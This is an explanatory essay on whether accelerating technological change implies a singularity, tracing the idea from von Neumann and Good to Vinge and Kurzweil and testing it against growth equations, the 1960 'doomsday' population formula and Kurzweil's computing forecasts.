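# Does accelerating technological change imply a singularity?

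## What the singularity claim says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event or period in which rapid, deep technological change transforms human civilisation and perhaps human nature. Its proponents usually place it around the middle of this century or earlier. In most versions, machines more intelligent than any person cause the transformation, though in some, people cause it by enhancing their own minds. The usual argument starts from the growth of computing power, which has multiplied decade after decade and would reach unprecedented levels if the trend continued for another few decades. Proponents infer that a break in history lies ahead. Others expect the trend to continue without such a break, or to flatten.

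The philosopher Thorstad lists among the singularity claim's defenders the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom and the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell. Many others have mocked it, most famously as the "rapture of the nerds". People disagree about the claim partly because the word "singularity" has taken on several meanings since the 1950s.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

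The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and "changes in the mode of human life". In Ulam's paraphrase, these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam gives the idea only that one sentence, offers no argument for it, and does not connect it to thinking machines.

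Both men would have known the mathematical sense of the word. A singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, such as zero for 1/x, whose size grows without limit as x approaches zero. Elsewhere in the obituary, Ulam describes von Neumann's way of forecasting politics as "a sort of analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is already known, which fails at a singularity. So the remark may have been about the limits of forecasting as much as about speed, though Ulam leaves that open. He reports that von Neumann was mostly right about the events that led to the Second World War and wrong about the calamity he thought extremely likely to follow soon after it.

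Seven years later, the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. He was modest about predicting the machines that would come after it, writing, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

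Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to the mechanism. In an interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he dates his first use of "technological singularity" to a 1982 panel. He ​then published a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which he calls "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. According to *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), he borrowed the term from mathematics, where it applies when a growth rate goes to infinity. His *Omni* text instead draws on physics, using the centre of a black hole as an image of something nobody can see into.

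The fullest statement of the claim is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, who seemed to him to have ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He saw four ways it could arise: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. All but the last depend on hardware, which had improved along a remarkably steady curve. Largely because of that trend, he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such promises for thirty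 years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023, but as of December 2026 the later of his two limits is still four years away.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a large readership and broadened it. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that evolution, first biological and then technological, uses the products of each stage to build the next, so that progress grows exponentially and the rate of growth itself rises. He estimated that the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly,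 and dated it to about 2045. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, fairly criticizes this definition as vaguer than the older usage, which meant the arrival of machine superintelligence. Kurzweil also quotes Ulam's sentence as if it were von Neumann's own, and replaces the words about the mode of human life with an ellipsis, leaving only the progress of technology.

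### Four claims under one word

A literal singularity is a finite date at which a growth formula gives an infinite value. Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil claims there will be one, but the historian Henry Adams came close to forecasting one. He measured progress by how much coal society burned, and in 1909 he drew history as a curve climbing towards a vertical line. According to *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), his formulas put the singularity at about 2025.

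Vinge claims that there is a prediction horizon, a point past which present models of human affairs fail. Vinge, who wrote novels himself, argued in *Omni* that a novelist who wants to set a story more than a century ahead has to put a nuclear war in between, because otherwise progress would have carried the world beyond anything the novelist could describe.

A transformation of society is a change in how people live and work as large as the one brought by farming or industry. Alvin and Heidi Toffler announced one in *Future Shock* in 1970. They observed that the output of advanced societies was doubling every fifteen years and that the doubling times were shrinking. They expected knowledge to replace factories as the source of wealth, and thought this change would be bigger than the industrial revolution. They could still describe the society they expected at some length, so a transformation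 can be enormous without there being a horizon beyond which we can't foresee what happens.

Transcendence is the claim that the outcome is a new kind of being or existence, not only greater capability. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their technology until no distinction remains between human and machine, or between physical and virtual reality, though he insists that the resulting world will still be human. Vinge was less comfortable with the prospect. In *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of his paper, Vinge (1993) reasons that a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and he wonders what fellow-feeling it could have with the soul it started as once it had grown great enough.

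The two best-known proponents therefore disagree about what is coming. Kurzweil embraces transcendence but largely rejects the horizon, because he thinks people can already reason abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life afterwards. For Vinge the horizon is central. The dictionary entry combines a radical transformation of society, machines overtaking human intelligence and "the transition to posthumanity" in one definition. This fairly reflects how people use the word, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether any of it is true.

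### The argument from acceleration

Eden and colleagues, who edited a volume of essays for and against the idea, reconstruct the reasoning that proponents share. They call it the argument from acceleration, and it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The history of technology shows that progress has been accelerating for a long time.
2. There are good reasons to expect the acceleration to go on for at least several more decades.
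3. If it does go on, technology will become so powerful that it radically transforms human bodies, minds, societies and economies.
4. So a transformation of this kind is likely.

The argument is inductive, so its premises limit how strongly it can support its conclusion. Suppose someone gives continued acceleration a 70 per cent probability, and gives transformation a 70 per cent probability if the acceleration continues. Those estimates are generous, but multiplied together they give the conclusion only 49 per cent support. Calling the transformation likely requires more confidence in the premises or some other reason to expect it.

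Writers on the singularity also differ on what is accelerating. They have measured computations per second per dollar, total economic output, the flow of energy through a system, and the spacing of milestones in evolution. The editors asked their contributors what, if anything, could be said to be accelerating. The answer matters because the argument needs the quantity that accelerated in the past to be the one that later causes the transformation. It is well documented that computation has become cheaper, but the premise about transformation also assumes that cheaper computation remakes bodies and economies.

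Most of the critics whom Eden and colleagues survey dispute the forecast that acceleration will continue. The physicist Theodore Modis, for example, holds that technological progress always levels off after a period that looks like acceleration. Others regard the transformation as one more apocalyptic fantasy. Even if all three premises hold, they support only the mildest of the four claims, that society will be transformed, and the stronger claims require further premises.

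The argument for a literal singularity needs a further premise about the trend. Technological growth must follow a formula that reaches infinity at a finite date, and it must keep following that formula until then. Acceleration alone is not enough, because a quantity can accelerate forever and still be finite at every date.

Getting from a transformation to a prediction horizon requires a further premise, that the models people now use to think about human affairs would fail after a change that large. Vinge reaches the horizon by appealing to minds greater than ours, which the argument from acceleration does not mention. Good's explosion would have to be added at the same point in the argument, as a reason to think that machines will take over the work of improving machines. Transcendence requires a different, more philosophical than empirical premise, that having vastly greater powers amounts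 to being a different kind of thing.

### What would count as a break

Eden and colleagues count a text as being about the singularity if it combines acceleration with discontinuity, and they found this combination in every account. But none of the premises they list includes discontinuity. They introduce it through words like "radical" and "disruptive", which describe how large a change is. A large change can still be gradual, as when a savings account grows to many times its original balance through compound interest.

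Suppose a saver puts $1,000 into an account that pays 7 per cent a year and leaves it alone. The money doubles about every ten years because each year's increase is proportional to the balance. The account holds about $7,600 after thirty years and about $868,000 after a century, with nearly half of that added in the last ten years. These balances all follow from the account's original terms, however surprising the last one may be to the saver's heirs. A forecast that simply applies those terms is extrapolated growth.

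The terms might also provide for a rate that doubles every decade, from 2 per cent in the first to 4 in the second, 8 in the third and so on. In fifty years the $1,000 would grow to about $276,000, compared with about $29,000 at a steady 7 per cent. Here the percentage rate itself is accelerating, but the growth still follows the schedule set in the contract.

A discontinuity would be a change that the contract did not provide for, such as the bank raising the rate on the 7 per cent account to 25 per cent after thirty years. One year later, the saver would have about $9,500 instead of $8,100. Although the extra $1,400 is far smaller than the $868,000 that the original trend produces, it is a departure from that trend.

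Nobody knows the rule that technological growth follows, so people have to guess at it from past growth. A rise in the growth rate can look like a break from the trend in a short record, but like part of a regular pattern in a longer one. Kurzweil reads the history of computing in the second way. By his figures, computer speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001, which correspond to annual growth rates of roughly 26, 41 and 100 per cent. He attributes the acceleration to feedback, in which more money goes into improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective. On this reading, the acceleration is part of the law of growth and can be extrapolated.

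Kurzweil uses the word "singularity" as a metaphor. In his 2001 essay he calls the event "a rupture in the fabric of human history", but a few paragraphs later he grants that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that the growth rates stay finite, though extraordinarily large. His 2005 book repeats the concession. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he told a critic that he had in mind the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are large but finite and it is hard to see further in. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he still calls the term a metaphor and gives 2045 as the date.

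Kurzweil reconciles the two statements by arguing that the curve will look like a break only to people with unaided brains, who cannot keep up with it. Those who merge with their machines will adapt as they go. The popular objection that exponential curves never reach infinity does not refute him, because he agrees that they don't. But if the curve runs smoothly through 2045, it is no evidence of a rupture, and the case for one has to rest on what people will be able to follow, or on what so much added power would do to them.

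## Which growth curves reach a singularity

Kurzweil's curve is finite in 2045 and at every later date, so it has no literal singularity. Some other growth curves do have one. The difference lies in how strongly a quantity's growth depends on the size it has already reached, and one equation covers the usual cases:

dW/dt = kW^a

In the equation dW/dt = kW^a, W is whatever is growing, such as knowledge or computing power, and dW/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time. The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent a sets the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by W gives the percentage growth rate, which is kW^(a − 1).

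When a is exactly 1, this rate is simply k, however large W becomes. Growth is then exponential, W = W0 e^(kt), where W0 is the starting value and e is about 2.718, and it is finite at every date. When a is below 1, the percentage rate falls as W grows, so W grows more slowly than an exponential. When a is above 1, the rate rises with W and the formula runs off to infinity. Integrating the equation shows when:

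W^(1 − a) = W0^(1 − a) − (a − 1)kt

Because 1 − a is negative here, the left side shrinks as W grows and reaches zero only if W is infinite. The right side falls at a steady pace and reaches zero at

T = W0^(1 − a) / ((a − 1)k)

This is hyperbolic growth, and T is the date of its literal singularity.

If W starts at 1 and initially grows at 3 per cent a year (k = 0.03), the formula with a = 2 diverges after about 33 years. The first doubling takes about 17 years, the next about 8 and the one after that about 4. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into the 33 years. With a = 1.1, each doubling takes 93 per cent as long as the one before, and the formula diverges only after 333 years. Under exponential growth, W doubles every 23 years indefinitely, and after 33 years it is only 2.7 times its starting value.

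| Value of W after | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 33 years | 100 years | 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.69 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 6.3 | 30 |
| a = 1 (exponential) | 1.35 | 1.82 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 20 | 8,100 |
| a = 1.1 | 1.36 | 1.86 | 2.57 | 2.84 | 35 | 10 billion |
| a = 2 | 1.43 | 2.50 | 10 | 100 | past the singularity | past the singularity |

For the first twenty years, the exponential and the curve with a = 1.1 differ by about 2 per cent, less than the error in most historical data, but only the curve with a = 1.1 reaches a singularity. The date of the singularity is also very sensitive to a. Lowering a from 1.1 to 1.05 moves it from 333 years to 667.

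### The missing knee

An exponential can also look on a chart as if it had a critical date, because the line stays near the bottom, bends, and then rises steeply. In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil calls the bend the "knee of the curve" and says that technology is just beginning to reach it, with explosive growth to follow.

But an exponential has no knee. Multiplying e^(kt) by ten gives the same curve moved ln(10)/k years to the left, so stretching the vertical axis only shifts the curve sideways. In the savings account at 7 per cent, the balance passes a tenth of its final value about 34 years before the chart ends, so the curve seems to start rising steeply around year 16 on a fifty-year chart and around year 66 on a hundred-year chart. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, drew one exponential on four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. He adds that one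 could define the knee as an absolute level that most observers regard as high, but he thinks this invites bias.

Sometimes it makes sense to use an absolute level, though. Kurzweil tells of a lake owner whose lily pads double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when the pads cover less than 1 per cent of the lake. A few weeks and seven doublings later, they cover all of it and the fish are dead. This is surprising because of the size of the lake. The pads grew by the same percentage all along, and had no water left to cover by the time anyone noticed. Someone who thinks the present is a special moment on an exponential therefore has to specify a level that matters, as the size of the lake does here. Human ability is the obvious candidate, but it is a fact about people that can't be worked out from the curve.

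The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues against the singularity on the grounds that an exponential curve has no knee. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which he wrote in 2006 and reposted twenty years later, he points out that an exponential plotted up to the present looks vertical at the present, and would have looked vertical at any earlier date too. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800 (he actually died in 1790), he would have put the singularity in 1800. Kelly reproduces a series of charts by Philip Winston, in which the curve at first seems to go vertical thirty years out. Winston then extends it ten years at a time. With each extension, the part that looked vertical flattens and the curve appears to go vertical at the new right-hand edge. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line. Kelly concludes that the singularity is a mirage that moves with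 the observer.

Kelly is right about exponentials, but a hyperbola diverges at a fixed date. On the curve with a = 2, forecasters in year 0 and year 25 both calculate that W diverges in year 33, even though growth has risen from 3 to 12 per cent between their forecasts. Kelly's argument therefore shows that a steep line on a chart is no evidence of a singularity, but it leaves open whether the growth law behind the line has one.

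### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil gives his growth law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and V is computing power per unit of cost. He first assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. It follows that dW/dt is proportional to W, which is the case a = 1 and gives plain exponential growth.

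He then adds the resources that society devotes to computing, N, which he takes to grow exponentially, as N = c3 e^(c4 t). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V:

dW/dt = c1 c2 c3 e^(c4 t) W

The percentage growth rate of W is c1 c2 c3 e^(c4 t), which rises exponentially. W therefore grows double exponentially, in proportion to exp((c1 c2 c3 / c4) e^(c4 t)).

A double exponential never reaches infinity, but it can become very large. If growth starts at 3 per cent and the rate itself rises by 3 per cent a year, W is about 5 after 33 years and 194 million after a century. After 300 years W has more than 3,500 digits, while the hyperbola with a = 1.1 has reached only 10 billion. The hyperbola overtakes the double exponential only in the last tiny fraction of a second before it becomes infinite in year 333. Knowing whether a curve has a singularity is therefore very little help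 in predicting how large the quantity gets beforehand.

Kurzweil also fits a double exponential to the computing power that $1,000 buys. In calculations per second, his formula is 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). It gives 10^16 in 2023 and about 10^24 in 2045. The doubling time would fall from just over one year in 2005 to eight months in 2045 and four months in 2100.

The appendix also includes equations that do diverge. If dW/dt equals C^W, with C greater than 1, knowledge grows slowly at first, in a logarithmic way, and then becomes infinite at t = 1/ln C. Kurzweil notes that even the "modest" dW/dt = W^2 has a singularity, as does any power above 1. He rejects all these equations because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because he thinks the data fit a double exponential.

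The argument from finite resources also rules out a double exponential that continues indefinitely. The double exponential above, which starts at 1 and 3 per cent, passes 10^90 after about 178 years. Kurzweil thinks the whole universe could perform roughly 10^90 calculations per second at most. Since finite resources mean that every one of these formulas fails eventually, the argument cannot show which of them fits best until then.

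His other derivation of the double exponential starts from networks. He argues that each user of a network with n users gains something proportional to log n, so the network's total value is proportional to n log n. He adds this effect to the growth of knowledge, writes dW/dt = W + W ln W, and gives the solution as W = exp(e^t). That function solves dW/dt = W ln W, without the extra W. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg 2009) gives the correct solution to the printed equation, which is exp(e^t − 1) if W starts at 1. The error is harmless because the two solutions differ only by a constant factor of e.

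Sandberg's more serious objection concerns resources, N. Kurzweil describes a feedback loop between computing and the money spent on it, but in his equations resources grow on a fixed schedule, regardless of knowledge, W. If they grew with even a small power of W, dW/dt would be proportional to a power of W above 1, and the model would diverge. Sandberg says any positive feedback from W to N would do this, which is slightly too strong, because resources that grew with log W would give a double exponential again. Still, Kurzweil's verbal account, taken at face value, is closer to the equations he rejects than to the one he adopts.

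### The speed explosion

A simpler argument that growth becomes infinite needs no calculus. It starts from the assumption that AI systems as capable as people take over the design of computer chips and run on the chips they design. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the result a speed explosion. He traces the argument to a 1985 article by Solomonoff and quotes a 1996 version by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which begins, "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work."

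Subjective years are years as the machines experience them. The first doubling takes two years by the calendar. The machines then run twice as fast and do their next two years' work in one, then in six months, then in three. The total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

The sum approaches 4 because each term halves the remaining distance. After n doublings the machines run 2^n times as fast, and 4/2^n years are left. At the end of each doubling, speed is therefore 4 divided by the years remaining, which is the hyperbola with a = 2. Chalmers adds that if each generation were also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years. He treats the speed and intelligence explosions as logically independent, since machines could gain either speed or intelligence alone.

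The argument depends on the premise that two subjective years of work are always enough for the next doubling. After ten doublings, less than a day and a half is left before the singularity. After twenty, the machines have one minute to design the next chip, build it and move themselves onto it. Faster thinking doesn't speed up a factory or a chemical process, so the premise would fail long before that.

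For a singularity to occur, the doubling times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If the nth doubling took 2/n years, the total time would be 2 + 1 + 0.67 + 0.5 + ... years, which grows without limit. The total would pass ten years at the 83rd doubling. By then the machines would be about 10^25 times as fast as at the start, but their speed would still be finite at every date.

The historian Michael Bess overlooks this difference in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*. Kurzweil expected twenty years of progress at the pace of the year 2000 to take fourteen years, and the next twenty to take seven. Bess keeps halving the interval and finds that after fifteen cycles, some 27 years on, all the change of the twentieth century would fit into eight hours, an absurdity he blames on exponential growth. But intervals that keep halving imply hyperbolic growth, and they do not follow from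 Kurzweil's rule that the rate of progress doubles every decade. That rule still gives a startling forecast, but no singularity. Under it, successive twenty-year portions of progress take roughly 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and the fifteenth takes about eleven months.

Other models in this family include human researchers. In Solomonoff's model, as Sandberg describes it, the research community consists of a fixed number of people plus the AI systems that a yearly budget can buy, and the price of computing falls faster as the community grows. Computing power per dollar initially doubles every four years. If the budget at first buys the equivalent of the whole human community each year, the singularity comes in under five years. If it buys only a hundredth of that, the singularity comes after about twenty-one years, which is less than five times as long.

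Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumes that each addition to knowledge (W) multiplies computer speed (V), so that V = e^W. If only people add to knowledge, it grows steadily and speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Moravec then lets computers contribute in proportion to their speed, so that dW/dt = 1 + V, and speed becomes infinite at a finite time. For a long time, the departure from exponential growth would be too small to notice. If speed would double every two years without the computers' help, computers are less than 1 per cent ahead of that trend fourteen years before the singularity and 58 per cent ahead just under three years before it.

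Moravec, a roboticist, considered V = e^W too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions and still found a singularity when speed grew as e^(√W), and even when it grew only as W^2. When V equalled W, growth was exponential. He could not work out what happened between W and W^2.

### The border between finite and infinite

Ord (2026) covers that gap in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* by replacing the power W^a with any function f, so that a capability A grows at the rate f(A). A small gain dA takes time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting value to infinity gives the time A takes to become infinite, and the curve has a singularity if the total is finite. Ord calls this requirement of a finite total the blow-up condition, and it applies as long as f never falls to zero along the way.

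For f(A) = A log A, the total time is infinite and growth is double exponential. Multiplying by log log A makes growth triple exponential, still without a singularity, but f(A) = A (log A)^2 does produce one. The threshold for a singularity therefore lies in a narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic growth, which the equation with W^a does not cover.

Not all curves with a singularity are hyperbolas. Growth at the rate A (log A)^2 outruns every hyperbola, though less of the rise comes at the very end. Growth at the rate e^A lags behind every hyperbola until the last instant, so it can diverge without ever producing a large number that anyone has time to notice. A curve of this kind that starts from zero and diverges after 33 years has reached only 9.4 one day before the singularity and about 21 one second before it. The a = 2 curve would have reached about 12,000 and a billion at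 the same times.

Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case because, within the family W^a, it needs an exponent of exactly 1. Sandberg quotes some growth theorists who still consider it the only acceptable case. They require that knowledge never become infinite in finite time, which rules out a above 1, and that it was never zero at a finite date in the past, which rules out a below 1. (The a = 0.5 curve in the table, run backwards, reaches zero 67 years before the start.) Sandberg replies that a simplified model need not hold for all time. Ord argues that exponential growth looks like a knife-edge partly because of the choice of family, and that if the functional form is uncertain, A log A deserves some probability too. That form would arise, for example, if A were the number of researchers and each one's productivity rose with the log of A. He grants that the strip of such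 cases is still narrow and that small diminishing returns could push growth out of it.

An exponent just above 1 can put the singularity very far away: at 3 per cent initial annual growth, an exponent of 1.001 puts it more than 33,000 years off. For any forecast of a few decades, that curve is practically the same as an exponential.

Ord's main addition is the generation time, which is how long it takes to complete one cycle of the feedback loop in which one AI system helps to build the next. The equations so far assume that every gain feeds back immediately, but real gains arrive in steps. If the steps have a fixed length, no singularity is possible, however large the gains become, because only finitely many steps fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. For example, if the a = 2 curve is updated once a year instead of continuously, W is only 12 in year 33, when the continuous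 curve is about to diverge. W then grows explosively, reaching 1.1 million in year 40, but it is still finite in every year.

A process with steps therefore reaches a singularity only if its generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, as in the speed explosion. The size of the gains matters much less, and even adding 1 to A in each round would be enough, provided that A grows without limit and the rounds shorten fast enough. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero, because designing a new chip-making process takes decades and improving the training of a model takes months. He concludes that growth in models of this kind is by default faster than exponential but never singular, although the continuous equations made such growth seem like a curiosity.

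Measured growth cannot settle whether a singularity will occur either. If a capability A grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, its growth would count as hyperbolic under many economists' models. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten points, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every time t. The blow-up condition depends on f at every level of A up to infinity, and measurements cover only a finite range.

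### Where the formulas stop applying

Physics rules out most literal singularities. Sandberg cites the Bekenstein bound, which limits the information that a region of given size and energy can hold. A system of one kilogram and one metre can hold about 10^43 bits. Expanding into space helps only for a while, because nothing travels faster than light and the volume within reach therefore grows at most with the cube of time. For a civilisation spreading at the speed of light, the annual growth rate of that volume would be 3 divided by the number of years since departure, which falls below 3 per cent after a hundred years.

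When a formula for a physical quantity gives infinity at some date, something the formula leaves out must take over before then. Physicists likewise treat singularities in theories of gravity as signs of where the theory stops applying. Sandberg argues that a singularity is no reason to discard a model, and that the model's fit to past and present growth matters more. Princeton CITP sees no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity. Divergence is nevertheless common among the models in Sandberg's survey, because modest increasing returns are enough to produce it, but there is no reason to trust those models all the way to the date at which they diverge.

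Some measures, however, can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is the mean time between a system's failures, which becomes infinite if the system stops making mistakes on some kind of task, even though its share of correct answers only reaches 100 per cent. He compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics, which disappears when one measures the same thing differently. Reaching such a singularity would be real progress on those tasks, but it would not make the system infinitely capable.

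The simplest correction for a limit is logistic growth, dW/dt = kW(1 − W/K), where K is the ceiling. While W is below a hundredth of K, the curve stays within about 1 per cent of an exponential. Growth then slows, and W levels off at K. Ord applies the same kind of limiting term to growth that is faster than exponential. Whether growth is modest or extreme before it levels off depends on the height of the ceiling, which the correction does not determine.

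Modis tries to estimate the ceiling of a growth curve from its knee, the point where growth begins to look explosive. In three examples (world population, American oil production and transistors on a chip), he judges that the knee came at between 3 and 28 per cent of the eventual ceiling. By this estimate, if Kurzweil's knee comes in 2045, computing can grow less than a hundredfold after that, to below 10^25 operations per second, whereas Kurzweil forecast 10^50. But Modis places the knees by eye, after arguing that an exponential curve has none. For population, the figure is 28 per cent if the explosion began in 1950 but 8 per cent if it began in the seventeenth century. Three examples with such uncertain knees are weak evidence for a ceiling twenty-five orders of magnitude below Kurzweil's forecast.

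Kurzweil's ceilings are far higher. In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), he puts the potential of a one-kilogram computer at 10^42 calculations per second, which is 10^16 times his figure for all human brains together. Chalmers gives no number, but he thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, and he expects that both speed and intelligence could go far beyond human levels in a relatively short time. A ceiling 10^16 times above the starting point would barely affect the speed explosion, because the 54 doublings needed to reach it would take only a few billionths of a second less than the full four years.

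A minimum generation time changes the curve much sooner. Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings are unchanged and take just under four years, leaving the machines 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, speed doubles every month, so growth is exponential, at about 4,000-fold a year, and there is no singularity. The machines reach the same ceiling in just under eight years instead of four.

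Ord considers a sequence like this quite plausible for AI research: growth at the pace of human researchers, then faster-than-exponential growth as machines shorten the loop, then a much steeper exponential, and finally a plateau. He also warns against taking comfort from the absence of a singularity. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, every year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, and companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond.

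## What the long historical record shows

The argument from acceleration rests on the premises that technology has long been accelerating and will continue to accelerate for decades. The records of population, computing and economic output are long enough to test these premises, and the date given in one famous forecast based on such a record has just arrived.

### The population formula that diverged in November 2026

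In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent a of about 2.01. The date 2026.87 is Friday, 13 November 2026, the doomsday date in the paper's title. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke. That day is von Foerster's birthday, and the paper gave a margin of 5.5 years either way.

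Biologists usually expect a population to grow more slowly as it becomes crowded, because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and that a larger coalition plays better. Their formula therefore lets the growth rate rise with population. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, with a typical error of 7 per cent. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his own day to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

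For three decades after publication, the population ran slightly ahead of the curve. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists a September 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds the population still ahead in 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also quotes, thinks the formula began to falter in about 1993. Both dates are close to the mid-1990s, when the two curves crossed.

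| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8.0 |

The population growth rate began to fall thirty years before total population fell behind the formula, so for decades the total alone would not have shown that the law had broken. According to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, the growth rate peaked at 2.3 per cent in 1963. The formula required only about 1.6 per cent that year, but it required the rate to keep rising, to 26 per cent by 2023. The actual rate in 2023 was 0.9 per cent.

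Von Foerster's formula failed because birth rates fell. Cohen says that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the formula but not of the paper, which ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat" to hold families to just over two children. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (2026) that von Foerster never expected doomsday and wanted to show that extrapolating from past data fails when a system can regulate itself.

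The date passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. The margin of error doesn't explain the gap, since moving the singularity to 2032 and changing nothing else still gives about 15 billion people for 2020. Our World in Data reports a United Nations projection of 10 billion in 2061 and a slight decline by the end of the century. The hyperbola fitted nineteen centuries of data and predicted the next three decades well, but it failed long before population came near any physical limit, because prosperity, which had once helped more children survive, began to lead people to want fewer.

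### Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil's evidence from computing covers a shorter period but a far larger increase. In his 2001 essay, he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. They belong to five paradigms, or basic methods of building a computer: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He argues that each method follows an S-curve and eventually exhausts its potential, but another then takes over, so overall growth continues. Moore's law describes only the fifth method. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

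The trend had already outlasted four technologies, which answers the common objection that it must stop when transistors can't shrink any further. Kurzweil also claims that the growth rate has risen, because the points bend upwards even on a logarithmic scale. Modis objects that this bend appears only when Kurzweil divides performance by price. Processor performance rises along one S-curve and cost falls along another, and the ratio of the two can take many shapes, some slower than an exponential. Modis also points out that the correlation coefficients printed on Kurzweil's charts don't show which type of curve fits best.

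Kurzweil's forecasts are a better test than the shape of his old data. The essay predicts that $1,000 will buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023, and the formula behind it gives 10^16 for 2023 and about twice that for 2024. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599, which is about $940 in 2001 dollars. It performs about 8.3 × 10^13 standard 32-bit operations per second, less than a hundredth of even the lower figure.

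That comparison is too harsh, because Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onwards assume the simple calculations that neural networks need, which he expected to be at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones. With 4-bit numbers, which some neural networks can use, the card peaks at about 1.3 × 10^15 operations per second, which falls short of his two figures by factors of about 7 and 14. The hardware is about three years behind his curve by this generous count and six or seven years behind by the strict one. He also expected a supercomputer to reach 2 × 10^16 by 2010, and the first machines of about that speed came in 2012 and 2013. These are respectable results for a forecast of more than a millionfold increase in price-performance.

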